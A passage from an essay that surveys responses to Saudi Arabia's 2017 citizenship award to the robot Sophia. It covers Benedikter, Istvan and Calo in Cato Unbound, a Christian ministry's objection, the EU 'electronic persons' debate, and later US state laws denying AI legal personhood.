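The essay is inconsistent about what Sophia was. It mocks the award by asking why Disney's mechanical Mickey Mouse should not be a citizen too, but it also calls Sophia a slave who had not consented to modifications, and a puppet cannot be a slave. The essay also accepts that robots might deserve citizenship one day, which Smith rules out.

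Professor Roland Benedikter made a political version of the claim in *Citizen Robot*, the lead essay of a 2018 exchange in the online magazine Cato Unbound. He argued that open societies depend on people using machines, and that citizenship for a machine "blurs fundamental boundaries" by making it equal to humans before the law. He thought democracies had more to lose than Saudi Arabia, because who counts as a citizen matters much more where every citizen has one vote than where a few people rule regardless of numbers.

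Democracies have good reason to be careful, but Benedikter went too far when he treated Sophia as a kind of United Nations citizen because Saudi Arabia is a member state. The United Nations does not confer citizenship, and a Saudi decision does not oblige any other government to admit robots. He also wanted Western governments and think tanks to work out when an AI should become a citizen, a question Smith considers settled.

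Reasons to Believe's *Does Development of Artificial Intelligence Undermine Human Exceptionalism?* comes closest to Smith's position. The Christian ministry warned that Sophia's citizenship set a dangerous precedent, and argued that better software would only improve the robot's mimicry and never make it self-aware. It concluded that only human beings deserve the rights of citizenship, because only they bear God's image. Smith reaches much the same conclusion without the religious argument. The ministry conceded that robot citizenship makes sense to anyone who sees the brain as an organic computer, so readers who do not share its faith have little reason to accept its conclusion. Its argument also has the same gap as Smith's, because if bearing God's image entitled people to citizenship, Saudi Arabia would owe it to every foreign worker in the kingdom.

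Peter Jesserer Smith, a different writer from Wesley J. Smith, gave another religious response in the National Catholic Register's *Saudi Arabia Makes Robot Citizen*. He feared that robots would learn from how people treat one another and apply the lessons more efficiently.

### Istvan's applause and Calo's shrug

Zoltan Istvan agreed that the award was a stunt but welcomed it anyway. In *Becoming Transhuman*, his response to Benedikter in Cato Unbound, he called it bold and said it helped force governments to think about robot rights. During a presidential campaign, he had already delivered a Transhumanist Bill of Rights to the US Capitol that covered "sentient artificial intelligences, cyborgs, and other advanced sapient life forms."

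In his 2018 essay, Istvan also wrote that refusing to extend human rights declarations to such beings would show how little people had learned from the struggles over women's suffrage and racism. Because the essay relied on that comparison, Smith's answer to it works well there, but Istvan set the comparison aside in his later *Newsweek* article.

The law professor Ryan Calo agreed that pretending a puppet is a citizen is dangerous, but he thought Benedikter's remedy was worse. In his reply in Cato Unbound, he advised readers to "note the ugly irony and move on." He argued that so much of the law assumes a human body that it would have to be rebuilt to include artificial people. His example was an AI that copies itself and demands a vote for each copy. He added that robots were already killing people on the roads and from the air, and that algorithms were making decisions about people's liberty.

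Smith wants opponents of machine rights to push back at every opportunity, whereas Calo thought that debating robot rights would waste effort. Calo also believed that AI was at least a century away from matching all of human cognition. Progress since then has made that estimate look much too long, which weakens his case for putting the question off. His advice about Sophia holds up better, because there was no real prospect of that robot voting.

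### What happened to the feared precedent

Several critics feared that other governments would follow Saudi Arabia. The closest parallel came before the award, on February 16, 2017, when the European Parliament passed a nonbinding resolution. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several options, including making the most advanced robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause." Mady Delvaux, who wrote the resolution, compared the idea to the legal status of companies.

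Hundreds of experts in AI and robotics signed an open letter against the proposal to give robots legal personality. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood for AI, reports that they called the idea "inappropriate whatever the legal status model" and that later EU proposals dropped it. The signatories went further than most of Sophia's critics because they also rejected legal personality modeled on that of companies.

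As far as public records show, no other state has made a robot a citizen in the nine years since the award. The nearest case, which Quartz mentions, is a chatbot that received official residence status in Tokyo's Shibuya ward in November 2017, but this did not make it a citizen of Japan.

Some US states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho banned legal personhood for AI in 2022 and Utah did so in 2024, and both bans also cover animals, objects and parts of the environment. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, quotes the Utah sponsor as saying that the bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it," although both laws leave companies as legal persons. Some surveys also count North Dakota, but its legislature removed the prohibition before passing its bill in 2023, and the law now only defines the word "person." Tennessee enacted a law in April 2026 that excludes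 AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

Other attempts have not become law. Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the bill stalled in the Senate, as HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports. An Ohio bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or leading a company, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). It was still pending in June 2026, along with bills in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

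The b. sponsors' reasons resemble those of Sophia's critics. Asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, Ohio's sponsor answered "imago dei," the image of God, which is the ministry's argument. Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He also said that companies must not be able to blame their machines for accidents, which is Bryson's argument. Tennessee's sponsors cited robot chief executives and chatbots on election ballots, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Washington's bill followed a local vote to give a river rights. None of the sponsors quoted in these accounts mentioned Sophia.

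Smith could call these laws the pushback he wanted, but like his "never," they make no allowance for how AI might change. The Regulatory Review objects that none of them expires or distinguishes today's systems from later ones. It cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade, and proposes that such bans lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them. If machines turned out to be conscious, Bryson's argument about liability would still justify renewing the bans, but a claim that machines could never be conscious would not.
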